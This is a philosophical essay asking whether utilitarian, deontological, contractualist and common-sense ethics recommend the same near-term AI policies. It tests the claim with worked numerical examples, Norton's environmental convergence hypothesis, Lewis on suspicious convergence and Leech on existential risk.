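# Do most ethical views recommend the same near-term AI policies?

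## The argument and the ethical views it covers

Governments and companies are deciding how to build, release and regulate advanced AI while philosophers still disagree about what makes an action right or an outcome good. Some people argue that this disagreement hardly matters for these decisions, because the main ethical views recommend the same AI policies for the next few years. This is the convergence argument. If they are right, nobody needs to work out which view is correct before choosing a policy.

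People with different ethical views might support a bill requiring companies to let outside auditors test powerful AI models before release. A utilitarian might vote for it because even a small cut in the chance of a disaster is worth more than the money and few weeks an audit takes. A deontologist might vote for it because a company that endangers people without their agreement owes them at least a check by someone with no stake in the launch. A contractualist would ask who has the stronger complaint. The public could reasonably object to a rule that lets companies vouch for their own products, and that objection seems stronger than the company's complaint about a short delay. Someone with no ethical theory might vote for it because students don't mark their own exams, and the state already inspects lifts and tests medicines.

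The bill passes without anyone having to argue about ethics. But the four voters share some beliefs about the facts: that audits catch dangerous models and that the delay is short. Anyone who thinks audits don't catch dangerous models will vote no, whatever her ethical views. The convergence argument concerns the disagreement that remains once people agree on the facts.

### The views

Utilitarians judge a policy by its effects on well-being, and they count everyone's well-being equally. Total utilitarians think we should maximise the sum of well-being, including that of people who may or may not come to exist. They think no act is wrong in itself, so imposing a risk on strangers, for example, is wrong only when, and because, it lowers the expected sum.

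Deontology is the family of views on which some acts, such as killing people or endangering them without their consent, are wrong even when they have better results. Almost all deontologists still care about results, and they disagree about whether preventing a large enough disaster can make such an act permissible.

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. To test a principle, they compare the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint anyone has against the alternatives. On the usual version, a million small conveniences do not together outweigh one person's grave loss.

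Common-sense morality is the mixture of duties, special loyalties and concern for results that most people apply without a theory. It has no rule for ranking these against each other, which makes it hard to refute or to get a precise answer from.

People who share one of the views above can still disagree about whose good counts. A person-affecting view counts only what is good or bad for particular people, here those alive now. An impersonal view also counts the value of possible future people and generations. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that with mature technology and no rival civilisations, the stars within humanity's reach could support something like 10³⁵ human lives, roughly 10²⁵ times the number of people alive today. A total utilitarian counts all of those possible lives as at stake in human extinction, not only the about eight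 billion that someone with a person-affecting view would count.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the moral value of a life were the square root of its well-being, for example, raising one person's well-being from 1 to 4 would add 1 unit of value, while raising someone else's from 100 to 103 would add about 0.15. The same three-unit gain would count nearly seven times as much for the worse-off person. Prioritarians still have to decide whether to count possible future people.

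A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. In the strongest versions, no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering, while in milder versions suffering counts for more than happiness. People with these views are the most likely to disagree with others about the importance of human survival, because a long future could contain a great deal of both suffering and happiness.

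### The argument in five steps

A near-term AI policy is a choice that governments or developers face within the next few years about how to build, release or regulate AI. Examples include the audit bill, a duty to report accidents, a limit on who may use a model's most dangerous abilities, and a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or delay in training or deploying the most capable systems.

Near-term policies are ones that somebody has to choose soon, though their effects may last far longer. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that values, institutions and distributions of power might become locked in over the coming century, meaning that later people could not practically reverse them. If they are right, some ordinary-looking statutes could matter for a very long time.

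It also helps to pin down the word "favour". A view favours an aim if a well-informed person who held that view would pursue the aim, other things being equal. The argument then runs:

1. Each of the main ethical views favours avoiding catastrophe.
2. Each favours keeping power distributed.
3. Each favours preserving options.
4. These three aims settle the near-term AI policies that matter.
5. So governments and developers can choose those policies without first settling which ethical view is right.

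Catastrophe means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or an event that kills a large share of humanity. Power stays distributed as long as no person, company, state or AI system gains so much control that nobody else can check it. Preserving options means preferring choices that people can revise after they learn more. The extra value a choice has because it can be revised is called its option value.

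The conclusion depends on premise 4 more than on any other premise, although premise 4 looks minor. This is because premises 1 to 3 are plausible only with the qualifier "other things being equal", and real policies almost always differ in other ways.

A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Score a policy by how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe (*c*), how much it spreads power (*p*) and how far it keeps options open (*o*), each measured against leaving things as they are. Its overall worth is then

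*w*₁*c* + *w*₂*p* + *w*₃*o*

where the *w*'s are the weights that a given ethical view attaches to the three aims. Premises 1 to 3 tell us that every weight is above zero for every view. They leave the sizes open. Positive weights guarantee agreement only when one policy does at least as well as its rival on all three scores and better on at least one.

Now suppose a proposal to put all training of the most capable models under a single state agency scores +3 on catastrophe, −2 on power and 0 on options. A person who weighs the first two aims equally gets 3 − 2 = +1 and supports the agency. A person who cares twice as much about power gets 3 − 4 = −1 and opposes it, even though both accept premises 1, 2 and 3. Using the formula also favors the convergence argument, since some deontologists would refuse to trade the aims off against each other.

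There is a real conflict between safety and distributed power. Bostrom and colleagues expect people of many outlooks to share the goal of "conditional stabilization", which means that if a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, somebody must be able to take drastic measures in time. Their examples are intensive worldwide surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Any of these might avert a catastrophe, but a singleton is also nearly the opposite of distributed power and could be very hard to undo.

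A second weakness of premise 4 is that the three aims leave things out, most obviously getting the benefits of AI soon. Bostrom and colleagues list speedy progress as a separate goal alongside safety, and say that the weight it deserves against eventual success "will depend on an actor's values". They add that superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) might bring medicine good enough to stop people dying of old age. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now could then care a lot about whether the technology arrives in time to save them. A slow and careful policy could do well on catastrophe, power and options and still look bad to that person.

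The audit bill avoids these problems because it is cheap and leaves open what happens when the auditor finds something. A working statute would need to set how likely a disaster must be before the company has to withhold the model. The four voters never voted on that threshold, and there is no particular reason to expect them to choose the same one.

Premise 4 would be true by definition if "the policies that matter" meant only those that the three aims settle. That would protect the argument but make it much less interesting. The argument's value depends on how many of the real choices facing governments and developers resemble the audit bill and how many resemble the state agency.

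### Who has made the argument

Nobody seems to have published a canonical version of all five steps, but people have defended parts of the argument. In *Existential risk as common cause*, Leech argues for premise 1 on the ground that most things anyone values require somebody to survive. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have proposed that people cooperate on AI policy without agreeing on a theory. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ethics of existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives five separate grounds for protecting humanity, which appeal to the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's place in the cosmos. Even premise 1 is disputed, however. *The need for convergence on an ethical theory*, a post on the same forum, argues that ethical theories give different answers on preventing extinction.

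The paper by Bostrom and colleagues comes closest to a full statement of the argument. They look for what they call a vector field rather than arguing for any one moral theory. In physics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in space. In their version, the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows which way the prospect of superintelligent AI should move a person who starts there. If you now give a goal such as economic equality an emphasis of *X*, then under the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would bring, you should give it an emphasis of *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). The method works only if *f* is reasonably simple, because if every ideology needed its own separate answer, *f* would be just a lookup table.

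Different ethical views sometimes recommend the same policies for recognisable reasons. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk from it, so anyone who gives fairness any weight should want her to share in the gains. Greater wealth also produces agreement. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could pay every person alive $40,000 a year. A person who cares only slightly about poverty and a person who cares about little else could then back the same scheme. The falling cost produces this agreement without changing anyone's values, and the audit bill got its votes in much the same way.

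The paper still falls well short of the convergence argument. Its subject is the arrival of superintelligence, which it treats separately from nearer-term questions about AI. It also argues for agreement only on the direction in which priorities should shift. Suppose one legislator gives safety a weight of 10 and another gives it 50, and the prospect of superintelligence should add 20 to both. They end at 30 and 70, so they would still vote on opposite sides of a rule that makes sense only to people above 50.

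Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, builds on John Rawls's term "primary goods", meaning things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies also have primary goods, which are useful whatever future their members are aiming for. His provisional list includes very low levels of catastrophic risk, and he separately recommends keeping a wide variety of futures possible. These two points correspond to premises 1 and 3. Distribution of power is not among his primary goods or his separate recommendations. He treats the choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down as an open problem that a good framework should help with, so the essay does not support premise 4.

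*Viatopia* has also drawn an objection about the step from aims to policies. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, defends markets and democratic institutions as the right tools for the far future. It criticises MacAskill's proposal, and the related idea of a "long reflection" in which a safe and stable world takes its time over moral questions, because they "sound liberal in the abstract but risk illiberalism when implemented". Whether or not the criticism is fair to MacAskill, this is a dispute between people who like the same aims but disagree about the institutions meant to serve them, and premise 4 requires such disputes to be rare.

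### Wei Dai's worry

A more basic doubt comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he claims that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many hard philosophical questions, and he can find only five ways to get them: people could solve the problems first and program in the answers; understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that into AI; have AI learn philosophy from humans; halt technological progress some time after AI arrives and reflect for thousands or millions of years; or build AI that stays obedient to its users, and hope that enough users care about the answers. Dai expects something to go wrong on every route because of human weakness, competition and the difficulty of coordinating. In *Some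 Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he writes that a powerful AI or human-AI civilisation guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale, and that philosophical errors are slow to correct, since people have worked on some problems for centuries without a final answer. In the comments on the first essay, he grants that we might "just get lucky" and find that a rough grasp of the questions is enough, but he doesn't think anyone should count on it.

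A critic gave a reply close to the convergence argument's in the comments on Dai's later post, *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). Dai had remarked there that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome, and that, at least from a selfish point of view, he is a bit more afraid of a dystopia run by AI that is safe only in some narrow technical sense. The critic answered that ordinary decent values are "good enough" to avoid most of the worst outcomes, and that the urgent task is to avoid extinction in the next few years, because extra time is "powerful optionality" for philosophy as much as for engineering. Both would welcome more time, but they disagree about whether the moral questions can wait. That disagreement matters most for near-term choices that are hard to reverse. Dai's worry applies in full to a developer's decision about which values to train into systems that millions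 of people consult, which may be harder to undo than an audit law.

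## What counts as agreement between ethical views

Whether the moral questions can wait depends on how closely the ethical views agree, and people use "agree" to mean different things. Suppose a government must decide how companies may release a powerful new AI model. Under a reckless policy, companies release it untested. Under a moderate policy, they first pay for an outside audit that takes a few weeks. Under a strict policy, they hold the model back until someone has shown that it is safe, which could take years.

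### Four kinds of agreement

Two ethical views agree on the worst option if both rank the same policy last. They agree on the ranking if both rank all the policies in the same order. They agree on the weight of an aim, such as safety, if both would justify giving up the same amount of money, time or freedom for a little more of it. They agree on reasons if both support a policy on the same grounds.

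People who agree on the worst policy can still disagree widely about the others. One person may like the strict policy best and the moderate one second. Another may like the moderate one best and think the strict one gives up years of medical progress. Both rank the reckless policy last. The room for disagreement grows quickly with more options. If two people rank the same policy last out of five, each could still rank the other four in any of 24 orders.

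With only two options, though, rejecting the worse one is the same as choosing the better one. The audit bill was a yes-or-no vote, so the four voters only had to agree that having no audits was worse. That was enough to pass the bill, but it gives us almost no idea how they would rank five different audit regimes.

A legislature can act without agreeing on a full ranking of policies, as long as all its members rank the same policy first. The rest of the ranking starts to matter if that policy becomes unavailable, for instance because a court strikes it down.

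People can also rank policies the same way while giving safety different weights. Suppose a light audit prevents 3 units of harm at a cost of 1, and a thorough audit prevents 4 units at a cost of 3. One regulator accepts a cost of up to 1 for each unit of harm prevented, and another accepts up to 1.5. The first scores no audit, the light audit and the thorough audit at 0, 2 and 1, and the second scores them at 0, 3.5 and 3. Both rank the light audit first and no audit last. Then better software cuts the cost of the thorough audit to 2.2, so preventing the fourth unit of harm costs an extra 1.2. The second regulator now prefers a law requiring the thorough audit, while the first still prefers one requiring the light audit, even though neither has changed their values.

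Views can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston compares two men who, for now, do the same things to protect whales. John admires the whales, while Jack runs the boat that takes people like John to see them. But if whales become so scarce that tourists stop coming, Jack loses his reason to protect them just when they most need it. So even someone who cares only about getting the right policy has some reason to care why others support it.

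The convergence argument works only if the ethical views agree on which policy is best among those governments could adopt. Its first three premises establish less than that, because they don't specify the weights. Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from agreement on the worst option, since almost nobody wants a catastrophe.

### Agreeing without a shared theory

The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for one way that people with different moral outlooks can live under the same rules. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes how people with different and apparently inconsistent doctrines can still converge on particular principles of justice for the community they share. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks the state has no business with anyone's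 beliefs. Rawls wanted each side to hold the principle for its own moral reasons, so that, unlike in a truce of convenience, it would keep to the principle even after becoming strong enough to impose its own doctrine.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes a similar approach to the values that people build into AI systems. He argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and encode it in machines. Otherwise, some people would impose their values on everyone else. He considers three routes to such principles, including overlapping consensus.

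However, Gabriel also questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers could first solve the technical problem of making AI follow values and then load in whatever values people choose. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This structure closely resembles utilitarianism, and Gabriel thinks it may be hard to guarantee that a system trained this way respects rights. A developer who leaves the values for later may therefore have already picked a method that suits some ethical views better than others. This worry may have less force now that companies also train models on written principles, in which a right is as easy to state as a goal.

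An overlapping consensus is agreement on principles. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for a more modest kind, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. For example, judges who could never agree on a theory of free speech can still agree that a particular protester should go free.

Stix and Maas think these agreements make sense under two conditions. The underlying dispute must look intractable, either because nobody expects to settle it soon or because people lack the time to reason it through, and there must be a shared practical problem that needs urgent attention. Stix and Maas also say such agreements have long played a part in constitutional law and helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

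Stix and Maas want to bring together two groups who work on AI policy. The first worries mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and the second about much more capable future systems. They identify four areas where both groups could back the same policies: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities shape what citizens see and believe. The first group might want those limits because of surveillance today, and the second because a future government could use such tools to lock in its values.

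The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s are an example of what cooperation can achieve. They maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals and helped create the conditions for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

However, the two AI groups differ less over ethics than over evidence and timing. Stix and Maas think the most important difference may be over how much anyone can usefully do today about distant developments. A utilitarian or a deontologist could belong to either group, so Stix and Maas's paper gives supporters of the convergence argument a model of how to cooperate but little evidence that rival ethical views agree.

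They also admit that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle. Because people skip the argument about why they agree, they may not know where their agreement stops, and it may collapse suddenly as AI changes. For example, the two regulators who ranked audits the same way had no reason to ask how much the other would pay for safety until the price fell.

Another danger is that people will agree only on words. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests, which is a policy, with a statement that developers should be responsible, which commits nobody to anything specific. They think a vague agreement like the second would discourage people from airing their differences without producing a policy. This is a problem for the convergence argument, because "avoid catastrophe" and "preserve options" look much more like the call for responsibility than like the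 certification scheme.

Finally, two groups that quickly settle on policy X might both have come to prefer policy Y if they had kept talking. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes that AI issues are urgent and the underlying debates are intractable, and that others might contest both assumptions. One way to approach the problem is to ask how much the groups would have gained from further discussion.

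### The value of moral information

The value of moral information is how much better one expects to choose after learning which ethical view is right. For example, a government choosing among the three release policies might have a credence of 0.6 in theory A, meaning that it is 60% confident that A is right, and a credence of 0.4 in theory B. A policy's expected score is the sum of its scores under the two theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory.

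| | Reckless | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under theory A (credence 0.6) | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Score under theory B (credence 0.4) | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Expected score | 0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

If only the reckless and moderate policies are available, learning which theory is right is worth 0, because the moderate policy is better under both theories and the government would choose it with or without that knowledge.

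The government now has a third option, the strict policy. If it has to choose without knowing which theory is right, the moderate policy is still its best choice, with an expected score of 8.4. But if it could find out first, it would choose the strict policy if A is right and the moderate policy if B is, for an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. Learning the truth is now worth 9.6 − 8.4 = 1.2, and this changed only because a third policy was added, since the theories and the government's confidence in them are the same as before.

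Whether two ethical theories seem to agree depends on how finely we divide the options. More theories will agree on whether to regulate AI at all than on which of twelve rules to adopt, so someone who wants to show that ethical views converge can usually find a question broad enough to do it.

Dividing the options more finely can also lower the stakes of disagreement. Suppose a firm policy, between the moderate and the strict ones, scores 9.5 under theory A and 8.5 under theory B. Its expected score is 9.1, which beats the moderate policy. The theories still disagree about which policy is best, since the strict one scores highest under theory A and the moderate one under theory B. But the value of learning which theory is right falls from 1.2 to 0.5, because the firm policy is nearly the best under both.

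This arithmetic assumes that a point under theory A is worth the same as a point under theory B, and it's hard to see what would justify that. A utilitarian might count points in well-being, while a deontologist might care about whether a policy wrongs anyone, and neither theory includes a rate for converting its points into the other's. The choice of rate can decide the result. If we divide all of B's scores by ten, the moderate policy gets an expected 5.16 and the strict policy gets 6.16, so the government should now choose the strict one.

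The case with two options doesn't have this problem. The moderate policy beats the reckless one under both theories, so it wins at every exchange rate and every level of confidence in A and B. The main advantage of agreement on a top choice is that nobody has to compare the theories.

A supporter of the convergence argument could reply that the value of moral information can be above zero, as long as it is smaller than the loss from waiting for the information. If settling the dispute between A and B would take thirty years, during which companies release models untested, then the government should adopt the moderate policy now and forgo the 1.2. This is a good reply, and Wei Dai's point that philosophers settle questions slowly makes it stronger. But it defends the conclusion of the convergence argument without using the premises. The government acts now because waiting would be worse, even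 though the theories recommend different policies and it may well be choosing the wrong one.

### Norton's convergence hypothesis

Environmental ethicists have argued for over thirty years about a claim much like the convergence argument. On a human-centred ethic, nature matters only for what it contributes to human lives, while on a nature-centred ethic, animals, plants, species or ecosystems matter in themselves. Minteer writes in *Unity among Environmentalists?* that environmental ethics emerged in the early 1970s as a rebuke to human-centred thinking. In 1973 the New Zealand philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth trying to destroy every species of plant and animal. He argued that if only humans ultimately matter, this man does nothing wrong.

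The philosopher Bryan Norton thought this dispute made much less difference to policy than people assumed. In *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991) he proposed the convergence hypothesis, which is that human-centred and nature-centred ethics support the same environmental policies. The human-centred ethic he had in mind was one he called weak anthropocentrism. It counts the beauty of nature and its spiritual and recreational value as well as its economic uses, both now and for future generations.

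*Converging versus Reconstituting Env Ethics*, a set of teaching notes on Rolston's chapter, distinguishes a logical and an empirical version of the hypothesis. The logical version is that consistently accepting weak anthropocentrism leads to the same policies as consistently accepting a reasonable nature-centred ethic. The empirical version is that environmentalists are moving towards the same policies even though they remain divided about values. You would test the logical version by working out what each ethic implies, and the empirical version by looking at which policies environmentalists support.

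Norton expected convergence because both sides need healthy ecosystems over the long run, whatever they need them for. Minteer reports his example of duck hunters and birdwatchers, who have different aims but both need the marshes that support migrating birds, so both campaign to protect the marshes. The history of American law also gives Norton some support. Minteer points out that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the cornerstone of US environmental law, refers to human welfare but not to nature having interests of its own.

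Norton also gave an awkward example. Two environmentalists work together to ban strip mining in a wilderness, one because she thinks the wilderness is sacred and the other because he wants people to be able to enjoy it. After they win, the second joins the local Chamber of Commerce in asking for a bigger parking lot, and the first opposes it because easy access would cheapen a sacred place. They had agreed that the mine was the worst option, but they disagreed about what to do once it was ruled out.

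Norton knew that coalitions shift like this and still thought that unity on policy was common enough to build on. But the example shows that a successful campaign can be misleading evidence of agreement. Anyone who had watched the two fight the mine but never asked about parking would have thought that the difference between their values didn't matter in practice.

Many of Norton's colleagues rejected the hypothesis, and J. Baird Callicott called it "dead wrong". In an early critique, *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis*, Steverson (1995) took the nature-centred view to imply that people should never let any species go extinct. He argued that Norton could not promise this, because Norton decides each case in its own context. Norton (1997), in *Convergence and Contextualism*, replied that saving every species in every situation is very difficult to defend. He also objected that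 Steverson's imaginary world, in which people have nearly complete biological knowledge, can't falsify a hypothesis about real policies.

That seems right if the hypothesis is empirical. But such a hypothesis holds only for circumstances like those where people have tested it. The convergence argument is supposed to guide decisions about a technology that keeps creating new circumstances, so its supporters can't set hypothetical cases aside so easily.

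Rolston objects for a different reason, which is that Norton gets the two sides to agree only by changing what counts as a human interest. For example, some sheep farmers don't want wolves near their flocks. Norton argues that the law should push them to accept wolves, because future generations would otherwise lose the experience of real wilderness. Rolston replies that the farmers wanted sheep to sell, and that Norton now tells them they really want to hear wolves howl. If we count every benefit that people could get from nature as a human interest, then the human-centred ethic will support whatever the nature-centred ethic does. Rolston thinks this means that the human-centred side has adopted the other side's position, rather than that the two have converged.

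*Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'* (Norton 2008) gives a partial answer in reply to the philosopher Katie McShane. She had accepted convergence for the sake of argument, but claimed that only a nature-centred ethic leaves room for loving nature. Norton says that her argument works only against a narrow human-centred ethic that he never defended. He says he loves wolves and sees no reason why loving them requires believing that they have value independent of humans. On this account, he has not broadened what counts as a human value, because he included love and awe from the beginning.

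I don't think we can settle from this whether Norton changed his position, but it matters less than what his position implies about policy.

Counting more human values makes convergence easier to defend, but the claim then describes fewer real people. A timber company and a farmer who wants wolves gone are also human-centred, and they are not moving towards agreement with Rolston.

Rolston also looks for cases in which nature's interests and ours differ. Two to three million ducks and geese used to die slowly each year in the United States from swallowing spent lead shot. Ducks breed so fast that these deaths had little effect on their numbers, and hunters lost almost nothing. Rolston thinks people who minded the birds' suffering for its own sake drove the change to steel shot. He describes another case in Nepal, where soldiers in a national park keep desperately poor people from farming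 land that endangered tigers need. Rolston supports this policy and doubts that benefits to humans alone could justify it.

Norton can answer some of this. He says that human interests and those of other species only "usually" converge. The teaching notes report that, when it comes to experiments that injured primates' heads, he accepts the moral standing of many individual animals but says such cases aren't his concern in environmental ethics. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the hypothesis. If the views only usually agree, a policymaker has to work out what each one implies to know whether her case is an exception.

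Other critics have tried to identify the exceptions. Stenmark (2002), in *The Relevance of Environmental Ethical Theories for Policy Making*, finds that differences in basic values lead to different policies on population growth, wilderness preservation and wildlife management. He also distinguishes people who value individual living things from people who value whole ecosystems. These two groups could disagree about wildlife. If deer are stripping a forest bare, someone who values the ecosystem may want to shoot some of them, while someone who values each deer may not.

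*Biotechnology, the Limits of Norton's Convergence Hypothesis* (2000) raises the objection that matters most for AI. It argues that Norton never shows that people who judge policies by their consequences will agree with people who don't. In his wetlands example, both sides want the same outcome, a healthy marsh. But someone who thinks that altering an organism's genes is wrong in itself won't be persuaded by good results. An argument for convergence on AI policy has to show that deontologists and utilitarians recommend the same policies, which is harder to show than what Norton's critics think he failed to show.

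*Convergence in environmental values* (2000) defends Norton, arguing that critics such as Callicott attacked his theory without seriously engaging with whether the hypothesis is empirically valid, which was the central question of his project. By 2008 Norton himself called the hypothesis a "patch" for people who still see a sharp split between humans and nature. He still found it useful but hoped that environmentalists would eventually stop needing it.

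Norton's disagreement with Rolston can be quite small. Norton once met a girl on a Florida beach who was collecting live sand dollars, a kind of flat sea urchin, so that her mother could bleach and sell them. According to Rolston, Norton would tell her to put most of them back, while Rolston would tell her to put back all of them. They agree about what is wrong and that she should take fewer, but they would still write different rules for the beach.

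### Suspicious convergence

There is also a statistical reason to be wary of claims that one option is best by two different standards. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis (2016) imagines a man called Oliver who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. Eleanor should be suspicious, because what is best for one purpose usually isn't best for another.

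Lewis describes a graph in which each point shows how well one option does by two standards. If the standards are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud, and with ten options there is a 1 in 10 chance that the same one comes top on both. If the standards match perfectly, the points form a straight line and the same option always comes top. Most pairs of standards are somewhere in between, and Lewis puts the main moral theories there. For example, Kantians and utilitarians both condemn assault and theft and approve of kindness, but they disagree about some well-known cases.

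Even when two standards are fairly closely related, the best option by one is often not the best by the other. One cause is trade-offs at the extremes. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but an elite runner trains for running at the expense of throwing. The other cause is chance. Only one option is best by the first standard, but many others are very good by it, and one of those is likely to have the other qualities needed to be best by the second.

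Two standards are much less likely to agree on the best option when there are many options. Suppose that scores on both standards follow a bell curve and have a high correlation of 0.8. With two options, the same one comes top on both standards about 80% of the time. As the number of options grows, that chance shrinks towards zero, even though the correlation stays the same. A supporter of the convergence argument can therefore expect agreement on a yes-or-no vote about audits, but much less agreement on the details of an audit law.

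Lewis suggests that moral theories agree as much as they do because philosophers test them partly against common moral intuitions and reject those that clash with them too often. The surviving theories resemble common sense, and so they resemble one another. If he's right, we should expect them to agree most about familiar things like lying and stealing, where people have firm intuitions. We have less reason to expect agreement about how much extinction risk a company may take to speed up medical progress, since few people have had firm intuitions about that for long.

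Lewis also thinks bias often explains claims like Oliver's. One warning sign is when a person accepts a major new moral consideration and then finds that it supports everything he was already doing. Someone who has campaigned for AI audits for years, and now finds that every ethical theory supports them, should at least consider whether bias explains the finding. But as Lewis says, a biased person can still be right, and Eleanor would be wrong to ignore Oliver's arguments because he loves opera.

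The natural reply is that policymakers only need an option that is very good by every standard, which is much easier to find than one that is best by every standard. Lewis himself accepts that the best option by one standard will probably be pretty good by another, and he thinks this gives people with different priorities good grounds for supporting each other's work.

Two ethical views are much more likely to share a policy in their top tens than to share a first choice. If two unrelated views each rank 100 policies, the chance that they put the same policy first is 1%, but the chance that their top tens share at least one policy is about 67%. With four unrelated views, the expected number of policies in all four top tens is only 0.01. Real ethical views aren't unrelated, so the true figure must be higher, but each added view shrinks the overlap unless it agrees closely with the others.

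The reply also depends on what counts as very good. If 10³⁵ possible lives are at stake, a policy that secures 99% of their value still loses the value of 10³³ lives, and a total utilitarian may not think that is close enough to the best. Most deontologists, contractualists and people with common-sense views can accept such a shortfall more easily, because they usually think that several policies are permissible and that a government may choose among them. A strict utilitarian thinks that only the best available policy is right, so she can vote for a policy the others also accept only if she expects that holding out for her favourite would do less good.

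## Avoiding catastrophe

Of the three shared aims, avoiding catastrophe should be the easiest for people with different ethical views to accept. Gavin Leech makes the most general argument for it in *Existential risk as common cause*. He imagines someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. If everyone dies, nobody will make any more art or enjoy what is left, so this person has a reason to care about human survival even without any particular fondness for humanity.

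The same goes for most other things that people value for their own sake. Leech borrows a long list of examples from Caspar Oesterheld, including abundance, wisdom, friendship, justice and monogamy, but also greed, crime and social parasitism, which itself depends on there being a society.

This gives almost anyone who wants more of something a reason to prevent extinction. Leech wants to show that preventing it is the most important thing to do, but he says this follows only if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and people can do something about it. Suppose the world would produce 1 unit of art a year for the next 10,000 years. If the art lover's campaigning raises output by 2% for 50 years, she adds 1 unit. Lowering the chance of imminent extinction by one in a thousand would save 10 units in expectation, but if she could lower it by only one in a million, she would save 0.01 and should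 stick to campaigning.

Leech was 70% confident in the argument and listed the people it doesn't apply to. They include egoists, nihilists, people who are very sure that nobody can affect the chance of extinction, and people who refuse to use probability estimates in moral decisions. He also exempts antinatalists (who think it is wrong to bring people into existence), people who think human life does more harm than good, and people who think that once there is enough of a good thing, more of it doesn't matter. Finally, he exempts "parochialists", who think their responsibility to those close to them outweighs their responsibility to any number of distant people. This exemption is broader than it may seem, because special loyalties are a big part of common-sense morality.

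A commenter on the essay pointed out that the same argument can be made for extinction. If everyone dies, pain, cruelty and racism end too, so anyone who mainly wants less of something bad seems to have a reason to welcome extinction. Leech replied that few people mainly value getting rid of something bad. The commenter thought that people agree even more about what is bad than about what is good, so the conclusion depends on how much weight each gets. The commenter seems right that whether a particular person should want humanity to survive depends on how she weighs the good things in the future against the bad.

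The argument also applies only to extinction, while the catastrophes in the convergence argument include permanent loss of human control. The art lover would have no reason to object to an AI takeover that let painters keep painting.

### Promoting and honouring

Leech's argument is aimed at consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, Pettit describes consequentialism as a generalisation of utilitarianism. Utilitarians think that only happiness is worth promoting, but consequentialists can think that other things, such as art, are worth promoting too.

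Leech uses another of Pettit's ideas, the distinction between promoting a value and honouring it, to explain who falls outside the argument. You promote honesty by making the world contain more of it, and you honour it by being honest yourself. The two can conflict. A journalist who wanted to promote honesty might lie her way into a company to expose its frauds, while one who honoured honesty would refuse to lie even if the frauds continued. Deontologists and virtue ethicists (who judge acts by what a person of good character would do) mostly care about honouring values. Leech thinks the argument may therefore not apply to them, unless preventing extinction is itself a duty or a virtue, or falls naturally under one, such as generosity.

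Suppose the managers of an AI company think it is wrong to endanger strangers. If they honour that principle, they will refuse to release a dangerous model. The principle doesn't by itself require them to spend money to stop a rival from releasing one, and it forbids them from burning down the rival's data centre. Managers who wanted to promote safety would care as much about preventing a dangerous release by the rival as preventing one of their own, and would reject arson only because of its likely consequences.

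Deontologists have a very strong objection to causing a catastrophe and a weaker reason to prevent one that somebody else would cause. Premise 1 requires only that they have some reason to prevent it, and most of them do. W. D. Ross, for instance, included a duty to help others in his deontological theory, although he made it weaker than the duty not to harm them. Leech mentions Pummer's claim that every minimally plausible honouring view must include some promotion, but doubts that a view can do this without becoming disguised rule utilitarianism, on which we should follow whichever rules have the best results. Ross's theory suggests that it can, since he never argued for the duty to help on the ground that following it would maximise anything.

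The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it matters less for governments than for companies or private people. Almost everyone expects a state to protect its citizens from others, as well as not to kill them itself, so a deontologist can support a law against reckless AI releases as part of the state's ordinary duties. But she will still care how the state protects people. She might refuse to support a policy that made people safer by lying to the public or jailing engineers without trial, while someone who simply promoted safety would accept it.

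### The deaths of people alive now

Nearly every ethical view, whatever it implies about future generations, condemns killing eight billion people. Leech first considered exempting people with person-affecting views from his argument, but decided that they probably have to act too if the chance of extinction within a lifetime is high enough, perhaps around 1%. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

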